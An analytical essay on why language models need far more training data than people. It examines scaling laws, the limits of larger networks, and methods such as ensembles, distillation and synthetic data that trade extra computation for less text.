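Byrnes argues that the amount of sensory data doesn't explain human intelligence, because people born blind are as intelligent as anyone else, apart from tasks that depend directly on sight. He thinks, without having checked closely, that more than 99% of the data reaching the brain from the senses is visual. He makes the same point about deafblind people. Patel raises the same objection, and adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far less language than the 200 million tokens he estimates for a typical person. That claim is doubtful for a deaf child in a signing family, who may get as much language as any other child.

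At a 2025 summit in Paris, LeCun's answer was that "for blind children, it's touch", as Brodsky reports in *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*. If touch belongs to the remaining 1% of the data, it can't make up the lost quantity, but it may well teach what a child would otherwise learn from sight. A child who handles cups and blocks learns that things are solid, that they fall and that one can hold another, and probably doesn't need 10^14 bytes to do so. This is a reasonable defence of LeCun's broader view that machines should learn from the physical world and not just from text. But it undermines the argument from quantity, because the blind child then learns the same things from perhaps a hundredth of the data.

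LeCun's figures for text don't count the pictures and video that current models also train on, and the comparison should include them. Training on images didn't close the gap in language in the BabyLM competition, but the models were tiny and there may be better ways to combine pictures with words.

### A trained model and an educated adult

Comparing an adult with a trained model is fairer than comparing one with an untrained model, since adults and trained models both have a rich prior. A trained model can learn a new task in context, from its prompt alone, or through fine-tuning, in which developers change its parameters by training it further on examples of the task.

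Language models can learn very quickly in context. A current model can often use a new notation after seeing one example, or unfamiliar software after reading the manual once. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra worked out new puzzle games in fewer actions than the median person on almost every level. Training by gradient descent can therefore produce a quick learner, much as EMPA learned quickly once it had the right concepts. But EMPA's programmers supplied its concepts, while a language model acquires its own through pretraining, and the BabyLM results suggest that it needs billions of tokens before it can learn in context at all.

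Fine-tuning can also work with little data. In the conversation *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun hopes scientists will be able to pretrain a general model on data from many sources and then adapt it to an experiment that has produced only a few measurements. He is much less impressed by how companies fine-tune language models on experts' answers. The possible questions are unlimited, so collecting answers becomes very expensive, and a model that seemed brilliant can fail on a basic question because nobody trained it on that version of it.

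In June 2026, Patel argued that even if pretraining only makes up for evolution and childhood, it doesn't explain why a pretrained model needs so much data for each skill that developers add afterwards. Companies that supply training data advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, or to write realistic securities filings. By his account, each such skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who produce examples, write marking schemes and explain their reasoning. An educated person, he says, doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts each task hundreds to thousands of times, where a student might do a textbook problem once or twice, and the model also gets many more problems.

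His evidence is about what developers buy, which may be much more than the minimum needed. A new employee has to learn how one office likes its documents, while a model has to handle the habits of thousands of offices and make few mistakes in any of them. Developers may therefore find it worth paying hundreds of experts, even if the first ten taught the model most of the skill. Many of the model's attempts also need only computation, since a program can mark them without an expert.

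Still, his point is a serious problem for the view that priors explain the whole gap. Evolution did not prepare people to write securities filings, and a frontier model has been trained on far more of them than a trainee lawyer has read. If priors were all that mattered, the model should need fewer extra examples than the trainee. Part of the explanation may be that people seldom write down how they do their work, so a model can be trained on thousands of finished filings without any record of how they were drafted. Another part may be that what a model learns quickly from its prompt is lost when the session ends, unless it keeps notes or somebody retrains it, while the trainee's brain keeps changing through months of practice.

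## Can a larger network make up for a worse learning algorithm?

People might also learn from less data because their brains are so large. A brain has at least 10^14 synapses. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 × 10^12 parameters, and Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that current frontier models have roughly 5 × 10^12. Yet DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on about 190,000 times as many words as a typical 20-year-old has heard.

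Larger networks learn more from each example. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* treats this as one of the most universal findings about how networks scale, with a larger model's loss falling further per example than a smaller one's on almost any task. So a language model with ten or a hundred times as many parameters might learn as efficiently as a person, without a better algorithm.

### Size and data in one formula

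The scaling law L = E + B/D^β leaves out the size of the model. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added it. They trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The new term, A/N^α, is the loss added because a network with N parameters can't represent everything there is to learn, even after perfect training. B/D^β is the loss added because the training data is limited, and E is still the unpredictability of the text itself.

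The formula's published exponents are α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. People usually call it the Chinchilla formula, after a model the same team trained to test its conclusions.

Training compute C is about 6ND, so a developer with a fixed budget can afford a larger model only by training it on less data. To find the best split, replace D with C/(6N), which leaves N as the only unknown, and set the derivative of the loss to zero. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives the algebra in full. The result is:

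αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point, making the model 1% larger reduces the loss by as much as adding 1% more data. With the published exponents, the size penalty is 0.82 (0.28/0.34) times the data penalty. Because α and β are close, the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes as budgets grow. Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter.

### What a larger network can save

Suppose a developer starts from this optimum and wants to reach the same loss with less data. Call the data penalty 1, so the size penalty is 0.82 and the two add up to 1.82. An infinitely large network has no size penalty, so the data penalty can rise to 1.82 without changing the loss. The data can therefore shrink by a factor of:

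(1 + β/α)^(1/β) = 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

No network, however large, could save more than that. Smaller savings also soon require much more compute. With a quarter of the data, the data penalty rises to 4^0.28, or 1.47, which leaves 0.35 for the size penalty. Reducing the size penalty from 0.82 to 0.35 takes about 12 times as many parameters. The model then processes a quarter of the tokens with 12 times the compute per token, so training takes about 3 times the compute. With an eighth of the data, the data penalty is 1.79, which leaves only 0.03 for the size penalty. Reducing it that far takes about 12,000 times as many parameters.

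Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) corrected the exponents in *Chinchilla Scaling*, using the results of 245 training runs that they reconstructed from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. The original formula fitted these results badly, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early and partly because the original paper had rounded β. Their fit gives α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which lowers the largest possible saving to a factor of about 7.1.

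| Data, compared with the optimum | Parameters (original exponents) | Training compute (original) | Parameters (corrected exponents) | Training compute (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2.4 times | 1.2 times | 2.5 times | 1.3 times |
| A quarter | 12 times | 3 times | 17 times | 4 times |
| An eighth | 12,000 times | 1,500 times | impossible | impossible |

It is therefore reasonable for a developer who is short of text to halve the data and train a larger network to compensate. Cutting the data much further isn't worthwhile, and under the corrected exponents no network is large enough to make up for having only an eighth of the data.

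### Using more data to get a smaller model

With a given amount of compute, developers have mostly chosen to train smaller networks on more data. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that training very large models on relatively little text, as developers were then doing, wasted compute. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute budget but had a quarter as many parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests and, once trained, needed only a quarter as much computation to process each token.

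Training on even more data than the formula recommends can save compute overall. *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that 20 tokens per parameter minimises the loss for a given amount of training compute but ignores the compute needed to run the model. With the original exponents, a model half the optimal size needs 2.4 times the data and 1.2 times the training compute to reach the same loss, but it takes half as much computation to run. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token in training and two in use, the smaller model needs less total compute once it has processed about 1.25 times as many tokens in use as the larger model would have needed for training, which a popular chatbot easily does.

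This trade has a limit too, since even infinite data would let the model shrink only about tenfold. But developers use much of this range. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), developers who want cheap models now train on up to 2,000 tokens per parameter, a hundred times Chinchilla's ratio. By the original formula, such a model is about a fifth the size of the compute-optimal model with the same loss and has trained on about 21 times as much data.

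Some of the measured gap between models and people is therefore a commercial choice. A developer willing to use a larger model could reach the same loss with a twentieth of the text, and an infinitely large network would need only about 1/180 of it. It is unclear how much of this applies to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because the formula describes models that use all their parameters on every token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses only some of them at a time, and it trained on about 670 tokens per active parameter but only 21 per total parameter.

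### Are people on a different curve?

Patel argues that size can't explain human learning. He estimates that a larger network can cut the data needed by at most about ten times, while people seem to be thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than models. He concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve, and adds that other constants would not change the nature of the result.

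His claim about the constants holds up well. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to a different collection of web text with the two exponents set equal, and got 0.353 for both, which again gives a limit of 7.1 times.

A more serious worry is that the formula simply adds the two penalties, as though the value of extra parameters did not depend on the amount of data. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this at Meta on their own training runs and on a larger public set called Farseer. The additive formula worked well in the middle of the range but made errors of several percent where models were very large for their data or very small for it. They got better predictions by raising the sum of the penalties to a power k:

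L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

On these two sets of runs, k was between 0.31 and 0.45, whereas the Chinchilla formula assumes that k is 1. When k is below 1, increasing both size and data reduces the loss more than their separate effects would suggest. Two models still have the same loss whenever the sums inside the brackets are equal, so the calculation of the largest saving is the same except for the exponents.

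| Training runs and formula | α | β | Largest possible saving in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, original | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| The same runs, corrected by Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| Meta's runs, additive | 0.34 | 0.31 | 8.1 times |
| Meta's runs, with k | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |
| Farseer runs, additive | 0.27 | 0.24 | 14 times |
| Farseer runs, with k | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |

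The more accurate formula gives a smaller saving in both cases. None of the limits comes anywhere near 190,000.

All of these fits have to be extrapolated far beyond their data to reach a brain. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and no model saw the same text twice. A brain has thousands of times as many synapses as their largest model had parameters, and a 20-year-old has heard only about 175 million tokens, or roughly two millionths of a token per synapse. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula's predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew between the runs used to fit it and the runs it predicted.

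The evidence from models trained on little data weighs against the size hypothesis, though. Besiroglu and colleagues could not fit the formula to the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter (all below 0.4). Those models did worse than the formula predicts, with losses up to 70% higher than those of models trained with similar compute, and nobody knows why. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of several sizes on between 100 and 400 million tokens, with repetition. The additive formula implies that cutting the data should raise the loss by the same amount at every model size, but in their experiments it raised the loss of larger models by more.

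The most relevant experiment is by Kim and colleagues, who used 200 million tokens, only slightly more than a young adult has heard. With ordinary training methods, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, because it fitted the quirks of its training text too closely. Kim and colleagues fixed this with much stronger weight decay, a technique that keeps pulling parameters towards zero and so discourages memorising. Larger models then did better again, and the results followed this formula, with N in billions of parameters:

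L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

The loss approaches 3.43 as the network grows, and the model with 1.4 billion parameters is already within 0.04 of that limit, so a network the size of a brain would gain almost nothing more. Repeating the data and combining several models can save more data, about fivefold in these experiments. The curve is based on only four model sizes, and the brain has some 70,000 times as many synapses as the largest model had parameters. But two of the usual objections don't apply, because these models were trained on repeated data and had about as much of it as a person gets.

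### Synapses, parameters and loss

A synapse may not be equivalent to one parameter. Branwen notes that many people read the neuroscience as implying that one synapse is equivalent to thousands of parameters. But GPT-3 has about a thousandth as many parameters as the brain has synapses, and he finds it hard to believe that it knows or does less than a hundred-thousandth of what a brain does.

The limits in the table apply to infinitely large networks. If even infinitely many parameters can't reduce the data needed by more than a factor of about 14, it doesn't matter whether a brain is equivalent to 10^14 parameters or 10^17. Synapses could still help if they learn by a different rule, but then the rule would explain the gap, rather than the size of the network.

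A weaker point in Patel's conclusion is that the formula measures only how well a model predicts text. With the corrected constants, a network with 10^14 parameters trained once on 175 million tokens would have a size penalty of 0.007 and a data penalty of 2.0. A model with about 47 million parameters would reach the same loss after 1.25 billion tokens. That model is smaller than the GPT-2 models in the experiments on children's speech, and its writing would be easy to tell apart from an adult's.

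But people may be about that bad at predicting text. Branwen points out that even GPT-2 seems to guess the next token better than people do, yet people are far better at most things one can do with language. Nobody knows what loss would correspond to an adult's command of English, so the formula can't place people on the models' curve or any other. People could differ from models mainly in how much they can do at a given loss. The calculation does show that enlarging today's models without changing how they learn would not let them reach their present loss with only as much text as a person encounters.

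### Training a very large network differently

The exponents describe a particular way of training, and a different way might change them. Cutting the data penalty to a tenth takes about 3,700 times as much data when β is 0.28, but would take only 100 times as much if β were 0.5.

*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes a way of training that might let a larger network make up for a worse learning algorithm, although Branwen labels the idea "unlikely". He thinks ordinary training goes wrong by reducing the loss too greedily. The network quickly finds a nearby solution made of memorised facts and statistical shortcuts, then keeps refining it. That solution works well on text like the training data but fails on unusual problems. The general solution is much further away, and a network has to give up much of what it has memorised to get there.

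Part of his evidence comes from an effect called grokking. In the original experiment, a small network learned the answers to a set of arithmetic problems by heart and failed on new ones. After much more training it sometimes began to solve the new problems too, because it had replaced the memorised answers with a method. Branwen wants to produce the same change in a language model, as follows:

1. Build a network with at least 10 trillion parameters and possibly more than 100 trillion. He expects the extra room to make it easier to move from one solution to another.
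2. Train it on about 100 million words, chosen to be as varied as possible and stripped of duplicates, so that memorising helps less.
3. Repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. High rates knock the network out of its current solution (the "catapulting" of the title), and low rates let it settle into a new one.
4. Keep going even if it performs badly for a long time.

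This would explain some odd things about people. A language model can memorise whole pages after reading them once, while adults forget nearly all of their early childhood but handle unfamiliar situations well. Children can lose half of their brain to surgery and still develop surprisingly well. A brain with far more synapses than its data require should be able to lose many of them with little harm, and the Chinchilla formula implies the same for a vastly oversized network.

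Branwen suggests trying the idea on arithmetic first. Researchers would set aside the hardest 0.1% of problems, the ones a model can't solve by memory or rough rules, and train small models of several sizes with ordinary and catapulting schedules. The most important result would be how fast the models improve on the hard problems as they get larger. Catapulted models could do worse at every size tested and still support the idea if they improved faster with size, since they would eventually overtake the ordinary ones. Researchers could then inspect the network to check whether it had learned a real method of addition. He proposes similar tests on image classifiers, using pictures designed to fool them.

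A full test would train a brain-sized network on about as many words as a child encounters, with an ordinary schedule for comparison. A network with 10^14 parameters needs about 8 × 10^22 FLOP to go through 100 million words once, so even a hundred passes would take less compute than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining. Memory is a bigger obstacle, because the parameters alone would fill 200 terabytes at two bytes each. Running the network would take 2 × 10^14 FLOP per token. At five tokens a second, roughly an adult's reading speed, that is about 10^15 FLOP/s, which matches the central estimate for a brain.

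Branwen knows of essentially no research on networks above 10 trillion parameters trained in this way. The best evidence so far comes from Kim and colleagues, whom he cites in support because they also combined oversized models, many passes over the data and strong regularisation (techniques such as weight decay that discourage memorising). These methods helped, but the gain was about fivefold, and they did not test Branwen's learning-rate schedule. A single failed run wouldn't settle the question, because nobody could tell whether the theory was wrong or the schedule was badly chosen without trying many other schedules.

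## Can extra computation replace missing data?

Until recently, developers had little reason to use text sparingly. The web supplied more than they had the compute to train on, so they tuned their methods to get the most out of each operation. A typical pretraining run reads most documents about once, in large batches that keep the chips busy, even though a model learns more from the same text in small batches. Contests to train small models as fast as possible also encouraged this focus on computation. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) points out that such contests rule out any method that gets more from the text but takes longer.

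Text is becoming scarcer than compute. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by 3%.

Repeating text during training is the least computationally demanding way to reduce how much text a model needs. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that up to four passes over the same text work almost as well as the same amount of fresh text. Four passes over a billion tokens take as much computation as one pass over 4 billion, so a model can be trained on a quarter of the text with almost no extra computation. After about 40 passes, more repetition adds very little, and any further reduction has to come from other methods.

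### 200 million tokens and unlimited compute

Kim and colleagues tested how good a model can get with only 200 million tokens of text but unlimited computation. For their baseline, they used the two usual options, repeating the text and enlarging the model, and stopped when either began to make the model worse. They then added two techniques.

The first was stronger weight decay, which kept the larger models from memorising the text. Many developers use a strength of 0.1, a default that goes back to GPT-3. The best strength was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters and 3.2 for one with 1.4 billion. With these settings, the models did best with 8 to 16 passes over the text.

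The second was an ensemble, a group of models trained separately on the same text, whose predictions are then averaged. Each model starts from different random parameters and reads the text in a different order. One theory is that this helps because text contains many overlapping clues to what comes next, and a single model tends to rely on only some of them. Models trained separately may pick up different clues. Large ensembles did best when each member made twice as many passes over the text with half the weight decay, even though each member then overfitted more. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did better than the predicted limit for a single model of any size.

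| Method, with 200 million tokens | Lowest loss | Data saving |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: repeated text, best model size | 3.75 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay, infinitely large model | 3.43 | 2.29 times |
| Infinitely many models of 300 million parameters | 3.27 | not reported |
| Infinitely many infinitely large models | 3.17 | 5.17 times |

The data saving is how many times as much text the baseline would need to reach the same loss. All but the first row are extrapolations. Among the models that Kim and colleagues trained, the best single model had a data saving of 2.09, and an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters had a data saving of 3.75.

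The extra computation can be estimated from their settings. Five such models making 16 passes each need about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP. If the baseline had 600 million parameters and made four passes over 750 million tokens (3.75 times as much text), it would need about 10^19 FLOP, so the ensemble would have used about 12 times as much. By the same estimate, the best single model used about twice as much as the baseline. The true ratios may be lower, because a baseline with more text might do best with a larger model.

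### Distilling the ensemble into a small model

An ensemble also takes a lot of compute to run, since every member processes every token. Distillation avoids this by training a small model, the student, on text that a better model, the teacher, generates. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text without a prompt, and trained a single new model of that size on a mixture of this text and the original 200 million tokens. The best ordinary model of that size had a loss of 3.57, and the ensemble had 3.32. The student reached 3.36, keeping 83% of the ensemble's improvement while needing an eighth of the compute to run.

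Distillation worked even when the teacher was a single model of the same size as the student. The student reached a loss of about 3.43, the predicted limit for an infinitely large model trained directly on the text. So most of the saving in data requires extra computation only during training, and the finished model can be small.

The models with lower losses also did better on other tests. The best ensemble beat the best baseline model by 9% on average on three sets of simple questions. In a separate experiment, Kim and colleagues trained an existing model with 3 billion parameters further on mathematics. An ensemble of eight, trained on 4 billion tokens, scored 40.6%, while an earlier team's settings with 73 billion tokens gave 39.2%. That is a much larger saving in data, but the comparison favours the ensemble because the earlier settings were not tuned to save data. Smaller batches alone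 raised the score with 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

### The Slowrun contest

In February 2026, the AI company Q Labs started NanoGPT Slowrun, a public contest on the same problem. Entrants get 100 million tokens of web text, and the model with the lowest loss on unseen text wins. One track limits training to an hour on eight Nvidia H100 chips and another to 15 minutes. The unlimited track initially allowed up to 64 chips for a week, which Q Labs estimated was 100,000 times the compute needed to train a simple model on one pass through the text.

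*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) converts losses into data savings by comparing them with the losses of ordinary models trained on 100 million to 2 billion tokens. An entry that matches the loss of the ordinary model trained on 800 million tokens has an eightfold saving. The table shows the results of this conversion for early entries listed by Q Labs.

| Entry (2026) | Training time | Loss | Data saving |
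|---|---|---|---|
| One large model with strong weight decay (26 February) | 47 minutes | 3.402 | 3.9 times |
| One model with an improved design (3 March) | 53 minutes | 3.295 | 4.9 times |
| Ensemble of eight models (27 February) | 6 hours 44 minutes | 3.264 | 5.2 times |
| Ensemble with an improved design (4 March) | 7 hours 8 minutes | 3.185 | 6.4 times |
| Ensemble in which each model also learns from the previous one (7 March) | 16 hours 1 minute | 3.126 | 8.0 times |

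Better network designs reduced the amount of data needed while adding almost no time. By 19 March, Q Labs had cut the data needed tenfold, using an ensemble of models with 18 billion parameters in total.

### 960 passes over the same text

The method in *q0* gets many different models out of a few long training runs:

1. A network with 1.8 billion parameters trains in cycles of two passes over the text. Each cycle starts with a high learning rate and ends with a low one, so that the network settles into a different solution each time. The program saves a copy at the end of every cycle.
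2. After the first eight cycles, the network also learns to match the probabilities that the previous copy gave to every possible next word. The text shows only which word came next, while the copy's probabilities also show which other words would have been plausible.
3. A small sample of text that no copy has trained on determines how much weight each copy gets in the final average.

Two runs of 64 cycles each made 256 passes in total and produced 128 copies. Together they reached a loss of 3.003, a data saving of about 12 times. In the largest experiment, five runs made 960 passes in total and produced 480 copies. The loss fell to 2.987, a data saving of 12.9 times. On three question-answering tests, the average score matched that of an ordinary model trained on 16 times as much text.

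By the usual rule for training compute, 256 passes take about 3 × 10^20 FLOP. But the network runs ten of its 30 layers five times for every token and also has to compute the previous copy's predictions, which brings the total to about 8 × 10^20. If the ordinary model it matches has a billion parameters, that model needs only about 7 × 10^18 FLOP to read 1.2 billion tokens once. So *q0* uses about 100 times as much computation to match it with one-twelfth of the text. The 960-pass version uses nearly 400 times as much, but this reduces the text needed by a factor of only 12.9 instead of 12.

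Part of the 12.9-fold data saving in *q0* comes from the choice of comparison. The ordinary models it is compared with do poorly when trained on little text, with a loss of 4.73 at 100 million tokens. The network in *q0* reached 3.80 after one ordinary pass through the text and 3.365 after four, which are already savings of 2.3 and 4.0 times. The rest of the method multiplies the saving by about 3.2. Kim and colleagues started from a baseline that could already train on its text more than once, so their 5.17-fold saving and the 12.9-fold saving in *q0* have different starting points.

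The experiment is also weak evidence against Branwen's catapulting proposal. Raising and lowering the learning rate helped, because it produced varied copies worth averaging. But when Mandal and colleagues continued a single run for very many cycles, the later copies were individually worse. This evidence is only weak because Branwen has in mind a network at least 5,000 times larger.

### New documents from old ones

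Another way to use extra computation is to have a model write more training text. Developers often get such text from a stronger model, but then the new model benefits from all the data the stronger one was trained on. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, avoided this by training the writer on the same documents as the final model. Their method has three steps:

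1. Find pairs of related documents in the collection, such as a scientific paper and a program that implements it.
2. Train a model to write the second document of a pair when given the first.
3. Give that model documents from the whole collection, and add what it writes to the training text.

Given a guide to the coffeehouses of San Diego, the model wrote an essay on espresso machines and beans. To do this it has to work out what a document is about. If c is the underlying concept, and d₁ and d₂ are the two documents, then:

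P(d₂ | d₁) = ∫ P(d₂ | c) P(c | d₁) dc

The last factor is the inference from a document to its concept. Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, so it never directly trains a model to relate one to another. Yang and colleagues blame the design of current networks, which can learn that A is B without learning that B is A. A better learner might notice the relations between documents without anybody writing them out.

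One experiment tested the method on a model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 200 billion tokens including repeats. With 10 billion different tokens, repeated 20 times, the model averaged 47.7% on six question-answering tests. With 200 billion different tokens, it scored 5.5 points higher. The method, which replaced some of the repetition with 75 billion tokens of new documents, raised the score by 2.3 points, or 42% of that difference. In a larger experiment, with 50 billion different tokens and a trillion processed in total, the method achieved 48% of the possible improvement.

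If accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the amount of distinct text, these percentages would correspond to reducing the data needed by factors of about 3.5 and 3. The real reductions are probably smaller, because the benefit of more distinct text levels off. In one check, training twice on 200 billion tokens worked as well as training once on 400 billion.

Yang and colleagues gave every final model the same number of training tokens, but this comparison leaves out the compute needed for the writer. The writer starts from a model already trained on the collection, so a developer without such a model might need about two training runs. The method also used an outside model to find related documents. In the smaller experiment, 15% of the writer's documents contained factual errors, compared with 2% of real ones. The writer's error rate fell to 9% in the larger experiment.

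### Practice on moving patterns

Briefly training a language model on data without words can save both text and computation. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) began by training language models on cellular automata. These are grids of cells in which each cell changes at every step according to a rule about its neighbours, as in Conway's Game of Life.

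The researchers used grids of 12 by 12 cells, with ten possible states per cell. A small random neural network supplied a new rule for every sequence, so the model could predict the next step only by working out the rule from the earlier steps. The researchers discarded sequences that a compression program could shrink to less than half their size, because these were too predictable. The model trained on 164 million tokens of these sequences before training on ordinary text.

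A model with 1.6 billion parameters then needed 1.3 times fewer tokens to reach the final loss of a model trained only on text, and one with 3 billion parameters needed 1.6 times fewer. These figures include the pattern tokens, which are equal in number to about 0.2% of the 98 billion tokens of web text used for the larger model. The computation falls by the same factor because the model processes fewer tokens.

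Starting with the patterns even worked better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. Most of the benefit was in the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate each token to earlier ones. The patterns contain no facts about language or the world, so they seem to have given the models a better prior for finding rules. The effect was smaller on harder tasks. On a set of school mathematics problems, the share the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

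### The price of saving text

The table compares the methods. Its third column gives each method's training compute relative to the compute ordinary training needs to reach the same performance with more text. The figures for Kim and colleagues and for *q0* are the rough estimates above.

| Method | Data saving | Training compute | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two passes over the text (Yang and colleagues) | 2 times | same | 3 billion parameters, 400 billion tokens processed |
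| Cellular automata first | 1.3 to 1.6 times | 1.3 to 1.6 times less | 3 billion parameters, 98 billion tokens |
| One model with strong weight decay (Kim and colleagues) | 2.1 times | about 2 times | 1.4 billion parameters, 1.6 billion different tokens |
| Ensemble of five (Kim and colleagues) | 3.75 times | about 12 times | 1.4 billion parameters per model, 1.6 billion different tokens |
| Documents written from the collection | at most about 3 times | about 2 times | 3 billion parameters, 50 billion different tokens |
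| *q0*, 256 passes | 12 times | about 100 times | 1.8 billion parameters, 100 million different tokens |
| *q0*, 960 passes | 12.9 times | nearly 400 times | same |

Extra computation can therefore replace some missing data, much as Atari agents replace real play with imagined play, but each further reduction in data takes more computation than the last. Better methods can reduce the computation needed. *q0* needed 56 passes to match an ensemble that had made 256. Each of its passes used more computation, so its total was probably between a half and a third of the ensemble's.

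Multiplying the savings together would be a mistake because the methods overlap. *q0* already includes strong weight decay and averaging. Its second step, learning from the previous copy, is a form of distillation, which can improve a model a great deal by itself. But when Mandal and colleagues removed that step from the full method, the saving fell only from 12 times to about 10.8 times. Methods can also fail in a new setting. Kim and colleagues found that strong weight decay didn't help in their mathematics experiment.

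Nobody has combined *q0* with cellular automata and newly written documents. If all three savings multiplied in full, the total saving would be about 70-fold. It would probably be much less, since training on newly written documents is also a kind of distillation.

### At the scale of the largest models

The best evidence that the savings would last with more text comes from Kim and colleagues, who repeated their experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. They fitted the lowest losses of each method with the usual formula, L = E + B/D^β. The values of E and β were nearly the same for all the methods. If they are exactly the same, the saving doesn't depend on the amount of text:

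data saving = (B of the baseline / B of the improved method)^(1/β)

But each curve uses only four amounts of text, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 20,000 times the largest of them. For newly written documents, the evidence from larger tests is mixed. The method achieved 52% of the possible improvement in predicting unseen web text in the smaller experiment, but only 17% in the larger one. The saving from cellular automata grew with the size of the model, though only up to 3 billion parameters.

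Even if the data savings last, they may not justify the extra computation. Suppose DeepSeek had trained on a twelfth of its text with 100 times the computation. It would have used 30 trillion fewer tokens, but it already had those tokens, and pretraining would have taken 10^27 FLOP instead of 10^25. Using more computation to save data makes more sense for a subject in which only a few billion tokens exist.

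### The remaining gap with people

A data saving of 12.9 times would cut the gap between DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a typical 20-year-old from 190,000 times to about 15,000, and the optimistic total of 70 would cut it to about 2,700. Both estimates of the remaining gap are too low, because DeepSeek's model has a modern design that already provides part of the saving *q0* counts. Enlarging the network can't close the rest, since size alone can save at most about 14 times under the scaling formulas, and these methods already use networks that are large relative to their data.

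*q0* trained its models on 100 million tokens, which is about 77 million words, or what a typical 11-year-old has heard. After 960 passes, the models together correctly answered 49% of a set of easy school science questions, where guessing gets about 25%. An ordinary model trained on 100 million tokens got 30%.

The largest version of *q0* used about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 1% of the central estimate for a brain over 11 years. A developer could therefore use about a hundred times more computation on the same text before matching the child. But if the data saving kept growing as slowly as it did between 256 and 960 passes, the extra computation would raise it only from 12.9 to about 17 times.

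## Does inefficient learning force a machine to run more operations than a brain?

Inefficient learning might raise a machine's training compute above a brain's lifetime total, or its running compute above a brain's rate.

### Training

A machine can take in 1,000 times as much data as a person and still use fewer operations if it uses less than a thousandth as many on each example.

A typical 20-year-old has heard about 175 million tokens of speech. At the central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain has performed about 6 × 10^23 FLOP over those 20 years, or 3.6 × 10^15 per token heard. The per-token figure includes all of the brain's computation, even what it used for sight and movement. The table compares this figure with those for two language models.

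| Learner | Tokens | FLOP per token | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical 20-year-old | 1.75 × 10^8 | 3.6 × 10^15 | 6 × 10^23 |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^11 | 10^12 | 3 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (pretraining) | 3.3 × 10^13 | 3 × 10^11 | 10^25 |

GPT-3 processed 1,700 times as many tokens as the young adult but used about 3,400 times fewer operations on each, so it used half as many operations in total. DeepSeek-V4-Pro processed 190,000 times as many tokens with only 12,000 times fewer operations on each, so its total was about 15 times the young adult's. GPT-3 shows that a system can learn from far more data than a person and still use fewer operations. But it was much less capable than a 20-year-old in most respects, so its total doesn't show that a developer could train a human-level system with that few operations. If the brain's operation count is at the high end of the plausible range,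 even DeepSeek-V4-Pro used fewer operations than the person.

The inference is much stronger if a human-level network has to be about as large as a brain. Training a network with 10^14 parameters takes 6 × 10^14 FLOP per token, so training would pass the 20-year-old's total after about a billion tokens, only six times as many as the person has heard. Small language models need 2.5 to 5 billion tokens before they begin to learn from a prompt. The totals in Cotra's neural network anchors are very large for the same reason, since they assume a brain-sized network that needs far more experience than a brain does.

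### Running a trained model

A trained model does not repeat its training whenever someone uses it. Take a model with 10^11 active parameters that produces 100 tokens a second, at two FLOP per parameter per token:

10^11 × 2 × 100 = 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s

This is a fiftieth of the central estimate for a brain, though still within the plausible range. If the same model slowed to five tokens a second, roughly an adult's reading speed, it would need 10^12 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the central estimate.

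The amount of training data doesn't appear in this calculation. If the developer had needed ten times as much text to arrive at the same parameters, running the model would take the same number of operations. Training on more data can even reduce that number, because it lets a smaller network reach the same loss.

So for any task that such a model already does as well as a person, inefficient learning has not pushed running compute above the brain's. But models are much better at some tasks than at others. GPT-5.6 Sol scored low on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 even though, according to OpenAI, it had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. Robots still can't do open-ended physical work. The brain's 10^15 FLOP/s also covers sight, balance and the control of a body, so part of the fiftyfold difference may be due to the model doing a narrower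 range of tasks. A machine that did everything a person does might need a larger network or several networks working together, and the calculation doesn't show how large they would be.

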